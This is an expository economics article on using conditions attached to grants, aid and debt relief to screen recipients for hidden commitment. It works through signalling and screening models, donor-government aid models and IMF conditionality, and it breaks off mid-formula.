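# Conditional Provision of Resources as a Screen for Unobserved Commitment

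## How accepting a condition can reveal what a recipient wants

Conditional provision of resources means giving money, goods or access to something scarce on terms the recipient must meet. Governments attach work requirements to poor relief, development banks attach policy reforms to loans, and states that control exports of advanced computer chips attach rules about their use. A giver usually sets a condition because it wants the required thing done, but the condition can also help it learn which recipients share its aims. The giver often cannot see this directly, and asking is little use because every applicant has a reason to say yes. If recipients that share the giver's aims find the condition easier to accept than those that do not, the giver can learn something from who accepts.

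From here on, commitment means a preference, namely how much a recipient itself values the giver's aim. Economists also use the word for the power to bind oneself to a future course of action. The encyclopedia entry *Screening And Signaling Games* uses both senses within a few lines. It first describes a government that takes a tough step now to show its long-term commitment to free trade, which is a preference, and then firms that make binding commitments about how they will respond to workers. A recipient can have the preference without the power to bind. For example, a finance minister may badly want a reform but be unable to stop a successor from undoing it. Binding matters here mainly on the giver's side. If a giver quietly softens its terms whenever a recipient refuses, recipients will learn to refuse regardless of what they want, and the giver can conclude nothing from a refusal.

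### Hidden types and who moves first

In economics, a party's type is a fact about it that it knows and the other party does not. Here, a recipient's type is either committed or uncommitted. In models of aid to governments, for instance, the hidden fact is a government's concern for its poor. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) illustrates the problem hidden types cause with George Akerlof's market for used cars. Buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so they will pay no more than the average car is worth to them. If the owners of good cars value them above that price, they keep them, and only bad cars reach the market. A donor can face a similar problem. When most applicants are uncommitted, the average grant may not be worth making, and committed recipients go without even though a grant to them would have done good.

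One solution is signalling, in which the informed side moves first and takes a costly action to show its type. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined workers worth either 1 or 2 to employers, who cannot observe a worker's productivity but can observe their education. Education does not make workers more productive, but each unit costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 1/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* then raises a worker's wage by 1. This costs a less productive worker y*, which is not worthwhile if y* is above 1, and a more productive worker y*/2, which is worthwhile if y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers, and employers are right to believe that those who reach it are more productive. This outcome is called separating because the two types act differently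 and so reveal their productivity.

Spence points out that if education cost both groups the same, everyone would respond to the wage schedule in the same way and education could convey nothing. Even when the costs differ, education can fail to separate the groups if it isn't available in the right amount. If workers could buy only one unit or three, one would not set the productive workers apart, and three would cost them more than they would gain in wages. Real conditions often offer similarly few options. A country, for example, either joins a treaty or stays out.

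The same model has pooling outcomes, in which both types act alike and the employer learns nothing. In one, nobody gets an education; in another, everybody does, because employers treat anyone without it as unproductive. The second should probably worry a giver more, because from outside the requirement looks like a demanding test that every applicant has passed. Spence noted that job prerequisites can persist in this way while conveying no information.

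In screening, the uninformed side moves first and sets terms that lead different types to choose differently. The classic treatment is *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976), in which insurers do not know which customers are accident-prone. The market ends up with one policy that gives full cover at a high premium and another that gives partial cover at a low one. Accident-prone customers care more about being fully covered, so they choose the expensive policy and reveal their risk. The cheap policy must offer too little cover to attract them. This leaves careful customers worse off, because they would prefer full cover at a premium that fits their own low risk, and no insurer can offer it without losing money. Nobody else gains from their loss, since accident-prone customers are exactly as well off as they would be if there were no careful ones.

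*Signalling* (Rasmusen 2005) distinguishes signalling from screening by timing alone. Someone who acts before the other side offers a contract is signalling, and if the offer comes first, the other side is screening. For a giver, the practical difference is who sets the requirement. In Spence's signalling model, the required level of education, y*, depends on employers' beliefs, and nothing in the basic model keeps it low. Raising y* from 1.1 to 1.9 makes productive workers get more education without sorting workers any better. If half the workers are of each type, all workers would prefer no signalling, with everyone earning 1.5. A giver that moves first sets the requirement itself, so it can look for the lowest one that still separates the types of recipient.

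Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) criticize Spence's model for the "rampant multiplicity" of its equilibria and Rothschild and Stiglitz's for often having no equilibrium. The second problem matters less for a single donor because it comes from competition. When few customers are accident-prone, a rival insurer can undo the sorting by offering one policy that both kinds of customer prefer. Several donors competing for the same recipients might run into this problem. Azevedo and Gottlieb also object that both models let people differ in only one hidden respect. This objection does matter for conditional grants.

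### The two constraints, and a worked example

To separate the types, a condition must satisfy two constraints. The committed recipient must be at least as well off accepting the grant and its condition as refusing both (the participation constraint), and the uncommitted recipient must prefer to refuse (the incentive constraint). Besley and Coate (1992), in *Workfare versus Welfare*, apply both to poor relief with a work requirement. If the work is too arduous, even the very poor stay away, as nineteenth-century administrators in Britain and India discovered, and if it is too light, people with better earning prospects pose as poor. A requirement between these extremes can separate the two groups because people who could earn a high wage give up more income for each hour of compulsory work.

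That last fact is an example of what economists call single crossing. For each type, a curve can be drawn through the combinations of condition and reward that leave it equally well off. The type with the higher cost needs more extra reward for each extra unit of the condition, so its curve is steeper everywhere and crosses the other type's curve only once. One side of the crossing contains offers that one type likes and the other does not.

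Suppose a grant is worth v to a recipient and comes with a condition of size c, such as the number of audits a year. Each unit of the condition reduces the recipient's gain by k, so accepting leaves the recipient with v − kc, and it accepts if c is at most v/k. Let v be 12 for both types of recipient, and let k be 1 for the committed type and 3 for the uncommitted type.

| Size of condition (c) | Committed recipient's gain | Uncommitted recipient's gain | Outcome |
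|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 6 | Pooling: both accept |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | Pooling: both accept |
| 5 | 7 | −3 | Separating |
| 12 | 0 | −24 | Separating |
| 13 | −1 | −27 | Pooling: both refuse |

Any c above 4 and up to 12 separates the committed recipient from the uncommitted one. Setting c just above 4 burdens the committed recipient least, leaving it with almost 8 of its 12. At c = 12, the giver would learn the same thing, but the committed recipient would gain nothing from the grant.

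Sometimes no condition will deter the uncommitted recipient and keep the committed one. If the uncommitted recipient values the grant at 36 or more, it will accept any condition up to at least 12, so any condition strict enough to deter it also deters the committed recipient. The same happens if the uncommitted recipient can fake compliance at 0.8 a unit. It then accepts any condition up to 15, and the committed recipient starts refusing at a lower level.

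### Value divided by cost

In general, a condition separates the types only if the committed type has the higher ratio of value to cost, v/k. Yang, Dworczak and Akbarpour (2024), in *Comparison of Screening Devices*, studied the same problem for ordeals, which are tasks such as queuing that burden the applicant and benefit nobody. They found that a person's choice under any such scheme depends only on this ratio, so two recipients with the same ratio will behave identically even if their reasons differ.

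A condition can separate recipients even when it burdens them equally, provided they value the resource differently. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) describe two applicants, one who would gain 100 units of benefit from a transfer and one who would gain 10. If both must undergo an ordeal with a burden of 11 units, only the first will accept. This suits poor relief, where the aim is to reach whoever gains most from help. It is less suited to finding committed recipients, because need raises the value a recipient places on the transfer (v) just as shared aims may, and the recipient most desperate for the money may care least about the purpose.

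If the grant in the example carries a condition just above 4, a committed recipient with other sources of funds values the grant at only 3 and refuses it, so the giver wrongly excludes that recipient. An uncommitted recipient in a financial crisis values the grant at 18 and would accept any condition up to 6, so it receives the grant. The giver can exclude the uncommitted recipient by raising the condition past 6, but then every committed recipient that accepts bears a burden two units greater, and more of them refuse. When need and commitment are both hidden, a condition sorts recipients by a mixture of the two, so the classic models, which have a single hidden dimension, become misleading.

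A giver cannot always tell from a condition which recipients are more likely to accept it. Hanna, Alatas and colleagues (2012) note in *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* that the rich lose more money by spending time applying for aid, but the poor may lose more wellbeing, so in theory a longer application could favour either group.

A condition that sorts recipients perfectly can still do little good. Yang and colleagues construct an example in which a designer can give a dollar to two thirds of a population split equally into poor, middle and rich groups. The designer counts a dollar's benefit to the poor three times, to the middle group once and to the rich not at all. One ordeal burdens all three groups almost equally, the rich slightly more. It can exclude the rich completely, but only if it is so difficult that it offsets nearly all of the dollar's value to everyone else, leaving a total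 benefit close to zero. Giving out the money at random yields 8/9. Another ordeal barely burdens the poor but burdens the middle group more than the rich. It admits the rich and excludes the middle group, whom the designer would rather help, but it yields nearly 1 because the poor keep almost all of the dollar's value. The size of the gap between the ratios matters as well as its sign. In the grant example, if each unit cost the uncommitted recipient 1.1 instead of 3, the condition would have to exceed 10.9, and the committed recipient would keep only about 1 of its 12.

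When the giver wants the audits or the clinics for their own sake, part of what the committed recipient puts into meeting the condition produces something useful. A condition is harder to justify when it is an ordeal, with no value of its own. *Screening Frontiers* (2026), which studies ordeals alongside income tax, requires an ordeal to sort people in the right direction and to make the tax better at distinguishing between them. An ordeal that only reduces people's surplus should be dropped.

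### When recipients can fake compliance

A recipient can fake commitment without forging documents. A government that was going to build a clinic anyway can accept a grant earmarked for clinics, build the same clinic with the donor's money and move its own money to the army. Economists call outside money fungible when a recipient can spend it on the required purpose and shift its own funds elsewhere. The donor sees a clinic, but the government has given up almost nothing to meet the condition.

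Partial faking does damage too. If the uncommitted recipient in the example could fake at 2 a unit, it would accept conditions up to 6. Separation would still be possible, but the threshold would rise from 4 to 6, and the committed recipient would have to meet it. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, finds this pattern in a model of job applicants who can buy help from AI. Easier imitation raises the standard that abler applicants must reach to stand out, and the extra effort can leave society worse off even when employers still learn everyone's ability. In other cases, able and less able applicants send the same application, and employers learn nothing from it. Evidence that AI cannot easily substitute for, such as a supervised work trial, can restore the distinction, but not always, because the firms selling the AI help change their products and prices in response.

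Screening is harder when recipients differ in how well they can fake. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) model an employer who fixes a hiring rule in advance, while applicants differ both in hidden ability and in their skill at inflating reports about it. As that skill becomes more unequal, the benefit of using reports shrinks towards zero under every possible rule, including complex menus of hiring probabilities. The best rule approaches hiring on what the employer can observe directly. The remaining benefit comes from hiring applicants with strong records outright and letting some of the others qualify through a report. The result assumes that, among applicants with similar records, skill at faking is unrelated to ability. If the two were related in either direction, reports might still carry some information.

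Spence used "signals" for attributes a person can alter and "indices" for those that are fixed. He counted service records as indices because nobody can change them in retrospect. This seems to give a giver reason to rely more on past conduct than on present promises. But a new recipient has no such record, and a long-standing one may have built its record under different leadership.

### Selection, incentives and what the giver cannot see

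Suppose a donor offers grants on condition that recipients spend 5 on schools. Those that accept spend 5 and those that refuse spend 1, a gap of 4. If those that accepted would have spent 4 without the condition, only 1 of the gap is an incentive effect, which comes from changing what recipients do. The other 3 is a selection effect, which comes from who accepts. Both effects can be valuable, but they call for different policies. A donor that mistakes selection for incentive might impose the condition on everyone and find that spending rises less than expected. Field experiments can separate the two effects by varying the terms after recipients have accepted.

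Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, argued that a religious group's burdensome prohibitions, such as those on dress and diet, can make rational members better off. The prohibitions make life outside the group less rewarding, so members put more time into the group (an incentive effect). They also deter half-hearted people who would have joined and relied on others' efforts (a selection effect).

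An incentive effect can also raise the giver's costs. In Besley and Coate's model, each hour of compulsory work displaces an hour of paid work, so long as the requirement is smaller than the hours the poor person would have worked anyway. The government must then pay a larger transfer to lift that person to the poverty line. Screening saves money only if keeping the better-off away saves more than these larger transfers add. Besley and Coate separate this screening argument for work requirements from a deterrent argument, in which unpleasant relief also changes behaviour, but before people apply, by encouraging them to avoid becoming poor.

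All of these drawbacks arise because the giver cannot observe the characteristics that matter. When the government in the same model can observe earning ability, the cheapest programme pays the poor in cash and requires no work from them. Nichols and Zeckhauser similarly conclude that if the relevant characteristics were observable, transfers could depend on them directly and nobody would need to endure an ordeal. A giver that could observe commitment would likewise fund committed recipients without testing them.

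If a giver could observe and enforce all the conduct it cares about, it would have little need to know whether a recipient is committed. It could write that conduct into the agreement, and an uncommitted recipient that signed would have to act as a committed one does. Screening is therefore worthwhile only when the giver cannot observe or cannot enforce some of the recipient's later conduct, and so has to rely on what the recipient wants.

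A condition reveals commitment only if the provider can observe compliance well enough to enforce it, and if recipients willing to comply also tend to act well where the provider can't observe them. Spence warned that a characteristic may be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because how hard it is to acquire can depend on one ability and not another. Similarly, a ministry with excellent accountants may find strict audits easy to accept, so its acceptance is weak evidence of which villages it will choose for new schools.

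## Poverty aid to governments with unknown priorities

Donors that want to reduce poverty often give money to a government instead of to poor people directly. Much of this money pays for projects, such as a clinic that the donor designs and runs. *Fungibility and the Choice of Aid Modalities* (Leiderer, 2012) reports that a typical African country around 2000 had about 600 projects under way and had to produce some 2,400 quarterly reports on them a year. The main alternative is budget support, which goes into the national treasury for the government to spend through its own budget. *How should donors give foreign aid?* (Jelovac and Vandeninden, 2008) reports from OECD figures that budget support made up about 5% of all aid in 2004 but as much as 45% in Uganda. Budget support needs less paperwork, but its results depend heavily on what the government wants to do with the money.

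A donor can make aid conditional on, for example, a minimum level of health spending, but it can check only part of what a government does for its poor. It can count clinics much more easily than it can find out whether they are well managed. Dell'Ariccia and Cordella (2002) modeled this problem in *Limits of Conditionality in Poverty Reduction Programs*. They found that conditions help when donor and government disagree about the budget, but also lead to an inefficient mix of spending when monitoring is imperfect. A donor that does not know how committed a government is can also use a condition to keep weakly committed governments from getting aid.

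### What the government and the donor want

Jelovac and Vandeninden fully specify a model of the same kind. A government divides its money between monitored social spending (M), unmonitored social spending (U) and everything else (O). The two kinds of social spending produce a "developmental good" equal to M^(1−a) × U^a, where a is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the unmonitored part matters. The donor cares only about this good. The government's payoff is the developmental good raised to the power α, multiplied by O^(1−α). The exponent α is the government's commitment, so a government with α = 1 would care only about the developmental good.

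Taking logarithms turns the payoff into a weighted sum and leaves every choice the same:

α(1−a) ln M + αa ln U + (1−α) ln O

A government free to choose spends in proportion to the three weights. The donor offers a fixed sum of aid and pays it only if M reaches a level the donor has set.

Suppose the government's revenue is 100, the aid is 40, and a is 1/2, so that both kinds of social spending matter equally. A committed government has α = 0.6, which gives weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. An uncommitted one has α = 0.2, which gives weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Without aid, the committed government puts 30 into each kind of social spending and the uncommitted government puts 10 into each. If the donor gives the 40 unconditionally, total social spending rises by 24 under the committed government and by only 8 under the uncommitted one.

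The split between monitored and unmonitored spending can differ from the split between buildings and management. Jack (2008), in *Conditioning Aid on Social Expenditures*, considers a donor that can influence only how a government divides its budget between social sectors and traditional public goods such as infrastructure. Everything within the education budget is then unmonitored.

### The best condition when the donor knows the type

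Suppose first that the donor knows α. If the donor requires less spending on M than the government would choose anyway, the condition changes nothing. If it requires more, the government spends exactly the required amount on M and divides the rest between U and O in its usual proportions, so a higher requirement raises M and lowers U. The developmental good is largest when M takes a share 1−a of all the money, which in the illustration is 70 out of 140. This amount does not depend on α, so the donor would like to require 70 from every government.

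Some governments would refuse, because accepting would leave them worse off than going without aid. If R is revenue, T is aid and M₀ is what the government would spend on the monitored item without aid, the strictest condition it will accept, M*, solves

α(1−a) ln M* + (1−α+αa) ln(R+T−M*) = α(1−a) ln M₀ + (1−α+αa) ln(R−M₀)

In the illustration, this ceiling is about 98 for the committed government and about 67 for the uncommitted one. Jelovac and Vandeninden prove that the ceiling always rises with commitment when all aid is budget support. This makes screening possible here, because the committed type has the higher ratio of value to cost. When the donor knows a government's commitment, the best condition is the lower of that government's ceiling and the donor's ideal. That is 70 for the committed government and 67 for the uncommitted one.

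Jelovac and Vandeninden instead recommend that the donor drop the condition for governments whose ceiling is below the ideal. They argue that even a condition such a government accepts would produce less of the developmental good than unconditional aid. I do not think this follows from their equations, whatever the value of a. The developmental good rises with M until M reaches the ideal, so any binding condition below the ideal increases it. In the illustration, the uncommitted government produces 14 with unconditional aid and about 23 when the donor holds it to 67. The model therefore seems to support Cordella and Dell'Ariccia's view that conditional budget support is always better than unconditional.

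Dell'Ariccia and Cordella found that the best amount of conditionality often does not rise or fall steadily with commitment. The illustration suggests one way this can happen, if "amount" means how far the condition pushes a government beyond what it would do with unconditional aid. A government with no concern for the poor would spend nothing on its own and will accept a condition of up to 40, the whole of the aid, so the donor can push it no further than 40. At α = 0.2 the push is 53, because a government with some concern will accept a more demanding condition. The donor has little reason to push the most committed governments, so the push falls to 28 at α = 0.6, where the government would have spent 42 with unconditional aid, and to zero at α = 1.

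### Tightening the condition to keep uncommitted governments out

Suppose the donor cannot tell the two governments apart and must offer both the same terms. The last figure in each cell below is the developmental good, which equals the square root of M × U when a = 1/2.

| Terms | Committed government: M, U, O; good | Uncommitted government: M, U, O; good |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 30, 30, 40; 30 | 10, 10, 80; 10 |
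| Aid of 40, no condition | 42, 42, 56; 42 | 14, 14, 112; 14 |
| Aid of 40 if M is at least 42 | 42, 42, 56; 42 | 42, 11, 87; 21 |
| Aid of 40 if M is just above 67 | 67, 31, 42; 46 | Refuses: 10, 10, 80; 10 |

If the donor requires 42, both governments accept and both show 42 in their accounts, which is a pooling outcome. Unmonitored spending is 42 in one country and about 11 in the other, but the donor cannot see this.

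To exclude the uncommitted government, the donor must require monitored spending of slightly more than 67. The committed government still accepts, but its unmonitored spending falls to about 31, barely more than before the aid, so it has many clinics and little money to run them. If it divided the same social budget evenly, it would produce about 49 units of the developmental good instead of 46. Monitored spending in the excluded country stays at 10, but would have been 42 under the looser condition. Dell'Ariccia and Cordella use the term aid rationing for withholding aid that would have done good in order to keep the types separated.

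The table also complicates the screening argument. The donor prefers the committed country's lopsided budget under the strict condition (46) to its balanced budget under the loose one (42), and would want a condition of about 70 even if it knew the government's type. Tightening the condition therefore causes this donor no loss in the committed country, and the excluded country bears the whole loss from screening. A donor with enough money for both countries would do better to require exactly 67, which both governments would accept.

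Screening does distort the committed country's budget, from the donor's point of view, when unmonitored spending matters more. If a is 0.7 instead of 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the donor's ideal condition drops to 42, which both governments would accept. Excluding the uncommitted government now takes a condition of about 59. This stricter condition lowers the developmental good from 47.6 to 46.1 in the committed country and from 20 to 11 in the other. *Budget Support Versus Project Aid* (Cordella and Dell'Ariccia, 2007) describes this pattern, in which a donor that cannot observe a government's type may impose a stricter condition to separate committed governments from uncommitted ones.

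The obvious reason for a donor to accept these losses is that aid is scarce. With a = 0.7 and a condition of 42, a grant of 40 adds about 15 to the developmental good in the committed country and about 9 in the uncommitted one. A donor with money for only one grant would rather find the committed country, even if it must use a condition of 59 and gain 13.5 instead of 15, because without screening it would have to choose at random and expect a gain of about 12. The advantage is small, and it would vanish if the donor could afford both grants.

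A donor can also try to monitor more of the budget. Gupta, Schena and Yousefi (2018), in *Expenditure Conditionality in IMF-supported Programs*, compiled spending conditions for 115 countries between 1992 and 2016. They found that conditions on how governments manage public money, such as budget execution and control, raised education, health and public investment spending in the long term. In the model's terms, better accounts can turn some of U into M, which reduces the need to guess what a government wants.

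### Budget support or projects?

In the discussion so far, a government has had to spend at least a given amount on the monitored item, whatever the source of the money. Aid can still be fungible when the donor builds a clinic itself, because the government can build fewer clinics of its own. Leiderer, following the economist Oliver Morrissey, also counts it as fungibility when aid for investment goes to consumption or aid for one sector goes to another. Leiderer cites theory and evidence that most aid is highly fungible between sectors.

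Under Jelovac and Vandeninden's equations, if the donor's projects are as useful as the government's own, the government withdraws 1 − α(1−a) units of its own spending on the monitored item for each unit of project aid to it. This is 0.7 for the committed government and 0.9 for the uncommitted one. If the donor spends 40 on clinics, the committed government cuts its own monitored spending from 30 to 2 and ends up with exactly the budget it would have chosen with 40 in cash.

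The uncommitted government would like to withdraw 36, but it is spending only 10 and can withdraw no more than that, so 30 of the 40 is a real addition. A project is therefore hardest to divert where the government was spending least. This helps to explain a result in the first draft of *Budget Support versus Project Aid* (Cordella and Dell'Ariccia, 2001). Project aid reduces poverty more than conditional budget support when aid is large relative to the country's own resources and the government is less committed, while budget support works better when aid is small and the government is more committed.

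The illustration reproduces the pattern if a project supplies equal amounts of both kinds of social spending, with the donor's own staff providing the management that the donor could not otherwise monitor. The table shows the developmental good, again with a = 1/2. Each budget support condition is set at the level that would be best if the donor knew the government's type.

| Government and size of aid | Project aid | Conditional budget support |
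|---|---|---|
| Committed, aid of 40 | 42 | 46 |
| Committed, aid of 100 | 60 | 65 |
| Uncommitted, aid of 40 | 20 | 23 |
| Uncommitted, aid of 100 | 50 | 33 |

Projects do better than budget support only in the last row. There, the uncommitted government spends all its own revenue on other things, but the project is so large that this hardly matters. With budget support, the donor can make the same government spend 100 on clinics, but the government then spends only 11 on running them.

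Jelovac and Vandeninden conclude instead that donors should give all aid as budget support. In their model, however, a project adds only to the monitored item, and the formula for how much of its own spending the government withdraws from that item is valid only while it has some left to withdraw. For the uncommitted government here, the formula would make the government's own spending on the monitored item negative.

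The evidence on this choice is thin and does not bear directly on screening. Cordella and Dell'Ariccia (2003), in a working-paper version of *Budget Support Versus Project Aid*, estimated a growth model for a panel of developing countries and found support for their predictions. Growth results can suggest which form of aid works better in which countries, but not whether strict conditions led uncommitted governments to decline aid. Leiderer reports that pilot evaluations in Mali, Tunisia and Zambia found some evidence that spending in the sectors donors cared about rose by more than the budget support received, the opposite of what fungibility would predict. Bourguignon and Gunning (2016), reviewing research on aid and institutions, conclude that the theoretical and empirical work is poorly matched. That seems right here, as the theory is mostly about a government's hidden preferences and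 the data are mostly about spending and growth.

### When a committed government pretends not to care

In Cordella and Dell'Ariccia's model, an uncommitted government wants to pass as committed to get the grant. A government may also be tempted to appear less committed than it is, to get more aid. In *Contracting for Aid*, Azam and Laffont (2003) treat the consumption of a country's poor as an international public good, meaning that both the donor and the government benefit when the poor consume more, whoever pays for it. Each therefore has a reason to leave the cost to the other, and an aid contract can prevent this by tying the transfer to what the poor receive. But the donor does not know how much the government cares about its poor, and so does not know how much it has to pay.

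An example, not taken from their paper, shows the difficulty. Suppose a programme for the poor costs the government 10 to run. A committed government values the result at 6 and an uncommitted one at 2, so neither would run it without aid. The donor values the result at 9. If the donor knew which type each government was, it would pay the committed one 4 and the uncommitted one 8, just enough for each to run the programme, and would gain 5 and 1 respectively.

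If the donor cannot tell the types apart, a committed government can gain by claiming that it cares very little and needs 8. The donor can either pay 8 to every government, which brings in both types and gains it 1 per country, or offer 4 and lose the uncommitted governments. Offering 4 is better for the donor if more than one government in five is committed. The poor in uncommitted countries then go without a programme that the donor would have paid for, because paying for it would raise the price of every other programme.

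According to Isopi and Mattesini's *Should Aid Reward Good Outcomes?*, Azam and Laffont conclude that contracts can induce governments to reveal their types, but that this may require denying aid to the "worse governments". Cordella and Dell'Ariccia's model leads to the same exclusion, but a donor would have to look for different warning signs. A donor that rewards governments for caring about the poor should distrust those that promise a great deal, while one that pays governments according to their reluctance should distrust claims of reluctance, since a finance minister who intends to fund primary schools may say that the budget has no room for them.

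### Matching grants and payment for outcomes

All of these schemes offer a fixed sum that a government either accepts or rejects. A donor can also tie the size of the grant to what the government does, in two simple ways. With a matching grant, the donor adds a certain amount for each unit of its own revenue that the government spends on the monitored item. With payment for outcomes, which Leiderer calls aid on delivery, the donor pays a price for each unit of a measured result, such as a child enrolled in school.

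In the illustration, suppose the matching rate is 4/3, so that the donor adds 4 for every 3 the government spends, and the price of an outcome is 0.8 per unit of the developmental good. The committed government then receives 40 under either scheme, as before.

| Scheme | Committed government: aid, M, U; good | Uncommitted government: aid, M, U; good |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grant if M is just above 67 | 40, 67, 31; 46 | 0, 10, 10; 10 |
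| Matching grant | 40, 70, 30; 46 | 13, 23, 10; 15 |
| Payment for outcomes | 40, 50, 50; 50 | 13, 17, 17; 17 |

Under the matching grant, the committed government contributes 30 of its own money and the uncommitted one 10, so the donor can infer their priorities from their contributions. The donor learns as much as it does from the strict fixed grant, but the uncommitted country gets a small grant instead of nothing, and all of that grant ends up in monitored spending. This result depends on the logarithmic payoff, which makes each government spend the same amount of its own money whatever the matching rate. With other payoffs, a government might contribute more or less when the matching rate rises.

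Paying for outcomes does better still, because the government has no reason to favour spending the donor can see. It divides its social budget evenly, and the developmental good rises to 50 in the committed country.

Both schemes can still mislead the donor about priorities. A matching grant depends on the donor knowing what the government spends of its own money, and a government can relabel existing spending to increase the match. It also favours rich governments. An uncommitted government with revenue of 300 would contribute 30, as much as the committed government with 100. The donor could look at the share of revenue contributed instead, but a poor country has to pay for essentials such as a police force first, so a low share may reflect need rather than indifference.

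Outcomes are an imperfect sign of a government's commitment because they also depend on luck and ability. School enrolment may fall because of a drought, or because a committed education ministry is short of competent staff. Isopi and Mattesini study this in a three-period model in which the local elite can divert aid from a project, which makes the project more likely to fail but not certain to. They find that the donor should tie each transfer to past results. After a failure, it should still give something if it puts great weight on the recipient's welfare compared with the cost of aid and the elite's temptation to divert it. Otherwise, it should give nothing. In their model, the donor is uncertain about the elite's actions, not its type, so a bad result reduces later aid without revealing anything lasting about the recipient.

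Leiderer doubts that the form of aid matters as much as donors think. In a model with hidden information and no transaction costs, budget support, project aid and aid on delivery are equally fungible and equally open to misuse for a wide range of governments. This could happen if the donor pays for outcomes only up to a limit that the government would have reached anyway, because the payment then works like unconditional cash. Both schemes in the illustration have an advantage because they keep paying for additional effort without limit, which a donor with a fixed budget may be unable to promise.

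A donor that learns about priorities in this way will probably want to use what it has learned, for instance by giving committed governments more later. Once governments expect this, an uncommitted one has a reason to contribute more than it would like for a year or two, so the donor learns less from contributions.

### Does screening punish the poor for their rulers?

People who live under an uncommitted government already get less from it, and usually did not choose its priorities. Rationing aid also deprives them of the donor's money. François Bourguignon, a former chief economist of the World Bank, made this objection in *Le Monde* in 2008, in a passage that Jelovac and Vandeninden quote. He argued that the countries that use aid least efficiently are the ones most in need, and that imposing severe conditions on them amounts to not helping them.

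The usual reply is that the money can still help poor people elsewhere. The strength of this reply depends on how much good a grant does in each country. In the illustration with a = 1/2 and a condition close to 67, a grant adds 16 to the developmental good in the committed country and 13 in the uncommitted one. But the committed country starts at 30 and the uncommitted one at 10, so the grant raises the good by about half in the committed country and more than doubles it in the uncommitted one. A donor that cares more about people who have less would prefer the uncommitted country and would have no reason to screen it out.

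The case for exclusion is stronger when most of what matters is unmonitored. If the uncommitted government accepts a condition of 67, its unmonitored spending falls from 10 to 8, because it builds new clinics partly with money that would have paid nurses in the old ones. If nurses matter much more than buildings, the aid could leave the poor worse off, in which case they lose nothing if the government refuses it. Before excluding a government, a donor should therefore consider how much of the benefit depends on what it cannot monitor.

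A donor can also give aid in another form to governments it excludes from budget support. Suppose the donor in the illustration offers each government either 40 in budget support, on condition that it spends at least 42 on the monitored item, or projects worth 40, split equally between the two kinds of social spending. The uncommitted government prefers the projects, because it can withdraw all its own social spending and have 100 left for other things, compared with 87 under budget support. The committed government can reach its preferred budget either way, so it takes the budget support if projects fit the country's needs even slightly less well than its own spending would. The two types then separate, the condition does not distort the committed government's budget, and the developmental good in the uncommitted country is 20 instead of 10.

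I prefer this way of screening to a very strict condition, but it has drawbacks. The donor has to be able to run projects well, including the parts it could not monitor if the government ran them. The committed country also produces 42 instead of the 46 it would under the strict condition. And the uncommitted government ends up with more money for its other purposes than it had before, which would be hard to defend if it spends that money on repression. Azam and Laffont also examine how multilateral institutions and local NGOs can reduce the problems that hidden information causes.

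Another possible reply to the objection is that refusing aid will push governments to care more. The models here don't support this, since they hold α fixed. *Recipient Governments' Willingness and Ability to Meet Aid Conditionality* makes the related point that attaching conditions to aid will not secure lasting reform in an unwilling country, although donors can influence policy in other ways. The threat of refusal also has to be credible, and donors have often paid even when governments broke the conditions.

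### Donors with priorities of their own

The discussion so far has assumed that the donor wants what is good for the poor. King (2026), in a draft of *Motivation and information in foreign aid*, drops this assumption and lets both donors and national leaders have any of three motives. Responsive donors and leaders want what the country's citizens want. Paternalistic ones care about results for citizens but judge those results by their own preferences, and self-interested ones care about inputs, such as which firms get the contracts. King measures citizens' welfare loss as the square of the distance between what a policy achieves and what they would choose, so a policy that misses by 3 units lowers their welfare by 9.

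In the basic version, the donor either sets the policy itself or delegates the decision to the leader. Citizens do best if whoever is closer to them decides. Suppose the leader is 1 unit away from what citizens want and the donor is 3 units away in the same direction. If the leader decides, citizens lose 1. But the leader's policy would be 2 units from the donor's ideal, so the donor keeps control and citizens lose 9. King shows that in this version an unresponsive donor never delegates too much and sometimes delegates too little.

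The result changes when leaders may be better than donors at carrying out policies. A paternalistic donor then delegates if the leader's aims are close enough to its own, even if they are further than its own from what citizens want. So the donor may delegate too much as well as too little. In both versions, the donor errs because it compares the leader's aims with its own rather than with the citizens'.

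King assumes that donor and leader know each other's types and leaves hidden types for future work, but the model seems to imply that a condition can at best identify governments that share the donor's aim. If the donor is paternalistic, these may not be the governments that serve their citizens best. The uncommitted government in the illustration puts 80% of its budget into other spending, which could go to the president's relatives or to roads that voters asked for but the donor does not count as poverty reduction. Jelovac and Vandeninden say that a government whose priorities differ from the donor's does not necessarily have worse ones.

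Conditional aid is a worse screen for a government's commitment to reducing poverty when the donor is self-interested. If the government must buy from the donor's own companies, its acceptance is mainly evidence that it is willing to please the donor or badly needs the money.

Opinion surveys could help tell these cases apart. King suggests them as one source of information about what citizens want, and includes a preliminary comparison of government and donor spending with citizens' stated priorities in Uganda and Burkina Faso. A donor could make the same comparison for a government that refuses its condition. If the government's budget matches what its citizens say they need, the refusal is poor evidence that it does not care about them. But King also finds that donors who keep control of policy have little incentive to invest in such public data.

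## IMF programmes as a test for debtor countries

When a country owes more than it is likely to repay, most of any extra income goes to its creditors, so its government has little reason to invest. Economists call this a debt overhang. If a creditor forgives part of the debt, the country may invest and repay the rest, leaving both sides better off. But some debtors would take the relief and invest nothing, and the creditor cannot tell in advance which ones.

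Marchesi and Thomas (1999), in *IMF Conditionality as a Screening Device*, proposed two ways for a creditor to test a debtor country's commitment. The creditor can grant debt relief only if the country buys back some of its debt or, if it lacks the cash, adopts a programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF lends foreign currency to governments running short of it. Vreeland (2003), in *The IMF and Economic Development*, lists its usual conditions as cuts in government services, higher taxes and interest rates, and devaluation.

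### Why relief is worth more to a debtor that will repay

Marchesi (2000), in *Adoption of an IMF Programme and Debt Rescheduling*, restates the model with two types of country. One has a high return on investment, and the other has a low return or little willingness to invest. A government that would like to repay but has nothing worth investing in therefore counts as the second type, so "willing" and "unwilling" here correspond only loosely to committed and uncommitted. The smallest amount of relief, R, that makes a willing country invest is

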